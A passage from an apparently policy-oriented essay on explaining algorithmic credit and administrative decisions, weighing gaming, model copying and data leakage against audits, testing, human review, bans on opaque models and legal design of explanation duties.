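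Rudin replies, and Busuioc and colleagues agree, that in a well-designed system, attempts to get a better score also serve the system's purpose. Some inputs, such as a criminal record or family history, can't be changed. Gaming is mainly a danger when a model relies on poor indicators. Busuioc and colleagues mention the use of water consumption to detect benefits fraud, a check that a claimant who knew about it could defeat by leaving a tap running.

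The reply doesn't cover every case, since borrowers can game even debt when the lender's records are incomplete. It is weaker still for tax inspections, where disclosing what triggers an audit could help people hide income. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) rewarded people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use. Decision rules designed to account for manipulation performed better than standard ones, which suggests that developers can sometimes solve the problem through design instead of secrecy.

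Copying is easiest when the model is simple. The same applicant could have passed with an income of €50,000 and a debt of €40,000, or with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000. In both cases income exceeds debt by €10,000. A competitor who saw both counterfactuals and guessed that the rule was a straight line could work out the lender's entire approval rule.

Larger models take more queries to copy, but some explanations reduce the number needed. A linear scorecard with ten inputs has ten weights and a constant, so a competitor needs the scores of 11 suitably different applications to solve for them. A gradient explanation contains all ten weights, so the competitor needs only one score to find the constant. Milli and colleagues (2019) found that attackers with access to gradients needed orders of magnitude fewer queries to reconstruct a model than attackers who saw only predictions.

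Companies that sell access to their models' predictions already risk having those models copied. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) copied a decision tree trained on German credit data from a commercial service in about ten minutes, using 1,150 queries and no explanations. A refused applicant gets only one notice, so copying is a more serious objection to allowing unlimited queries, as some reformers want, than to requiring ordinary notices.

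A lender can leak personal data if it explains a refusal by pointing to a real customer with a similar profile whom it approved, because a neighbour might recognise that customer. The lender can avoid this by using an invented profile. An attacker might also try to find out whether a known person's record was in the training data, which would be revealing if, for example, the data contained only people who had defaulted. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of this information.

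| Harm | What researchers have shown | What these experiments don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | People change measurable behaviour when an algorithm rewards it | That short lists of reasons make credit scoring unreliable |
| Copying | Attackers can rebuild models through repeated queries, and faster with gradients | That competitors can rebuild a large network from letters to individuals |
| Leaked personal data | Some explanations help to reveal whose records were in the training data | That an ordinary refusal letter exposes another borrower |

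American lenders have given reasons for refusals since the 1970s and still rely on credit scores, so giving a few reasons evidently doesn't make scoring unworkable. The evidence supports limiting queries and withholding raw gradients from the public, but it doesn't justify a lender refusing to explain its decisions at all.

### Faults that other tools would catch

Legislators have several options. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, examined 129 enacted and unenacted rules from Europe, the United States and Canada, 90% of them American. They found six recurring requirements: human involvement, assessments, audits, disclosures, inventories of systems, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The review classified the rules but did not assess how well they work.

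The table compares explanations with five other tools on the same four faults. It assumes that each tool works roughly as intended, but New York City's audits show that this is optimistic.

| Tool | Wrong entry in one person's file | Disparity between groups | Relevant fact missing from the data | Bad rule applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation to the applicant | Yes, if it shows the entry | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
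| Performance testing | No | Yes, if it reports each group | No | If the rule reduces accuracy |
| Independent audit | Rarely | Yes, with adequate data | Rarely | Yes, with access to the model |
| Duty to justify the decision | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer checks the file | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Ban on opaque models | No | Sometimes, before use | No | Yes, before use |

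Performance testing can catch low accuracy that no individual letter would show, but only if the tester looks beyond the average. Suppose a hospital's system is right for 97% of 900 patients from the majority population and 77% of 100 patients from a minority. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so a tester who checked only that figure could miss the lower accuracy for minority patients.

Testing can also expose a bad rule before it affects anyone. In 2020, Britain replaced school examinations with calculated grades that took account of each school's expected performance, and students at weaker schools received lower grades. A student given an honest explanation would have learned that her school had counted against her, but only after she had received the grade. Comparing results across schools could have revealed the problem before then. Taylor recommends this focus on outcomes because people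 often want reasons that an opaque system can't supply.

Independent auditors can find disparities that a company overlooked or preferred not to report. They need better access than a published summary provides, and someone has to act on their findings.

An explanation can be accurate without showing that a decision was justified. If a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, an explanation can be accurate if it only states that fact. A duty to justify decisions would require the lender to say why a postcode is a good reason to refuse someone a loan. But a justification can hide the real reasons for a decision, so this duty should be added to the duty to disclose those reasons.

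Human review is the best way to account for facts missing from the model's data, such as an illness that explains a year of missed payments. It is much less reliable as a general check on accuracy, because the recruiters became less careful when their software improved.

The most drastic option is to ban opaque models, which Bordt and colleagues saw as the only way to end companies' discretion over explanations. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and people have no chance to learn how to follow the rules. Busuioc and colleagues want public bodies to first consider whether a readable model could do the job.

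The harm from banning opaque models depends on the data they use. A ban would probably do little harm in a benefits office that works from forms, but banning neural networks that read medical scans could lead to deaths. A readable model can still be unfair, but people can see its rules and argue about them before anyone uses it.

### Who is told, what must be true and what the rule prescribes

Many of these disagreements narrow once a law specifies who should receive which information. An applicant needs her data, the real reasons for the decision and a way to object. An auditor needs the working model and its results for each group. The public needs to know that a system exists, what it is for and how often it fails. Public Law Project proposes a similar scheme for British authorities, with explanations for individuals, a compulsory public register of tools, and links to the register wherever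 people deal with such a system.

Dividing the information this way also limits copying, because only auditors and regulators get the full model. But if auditors and regulators must also keep their findings confidential, journalists and researchers can't use them to warn the public about problems. A better rule would protect the model's details but still require publication of error rates and disparities.

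Requiring faithful explanations by law is not enough, because refused applicants can rarely check whether the reasons they receive are the real ones, which European and American law already require. A regulator could require lenders to keep each application and the version of the model that assessed it, then rerun the cases behind a random sample of letters. If a letter said the applicant would be approved with a debt of €20,000, the model should approve that profile. Reasons based on Shapley values are harder to check, because the regulator would also need to know the comparison group.

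France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 prescribes the contents of an explanation in technical terms. People affected by an administrative decision can ask how far an algorithm contributed, which data it used and where the data came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to their case, with weights where appropriate. These requirements suit a formula with named factors, but Edwards and Veale point out that a court might find weights inappropriate when a model's inputs don't correspond to anything the person would recognise.

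A rule that required SHAP or another current method would be easy to check, but it would soon be outdated and developers could still get around it. A rule could instead require an outcome, for example that applicants can tell which of their data counted against them, and it would still apply if the technology changed. Regulators would then have to test explanations by asking real readers what each one means, not just whether it is clear.
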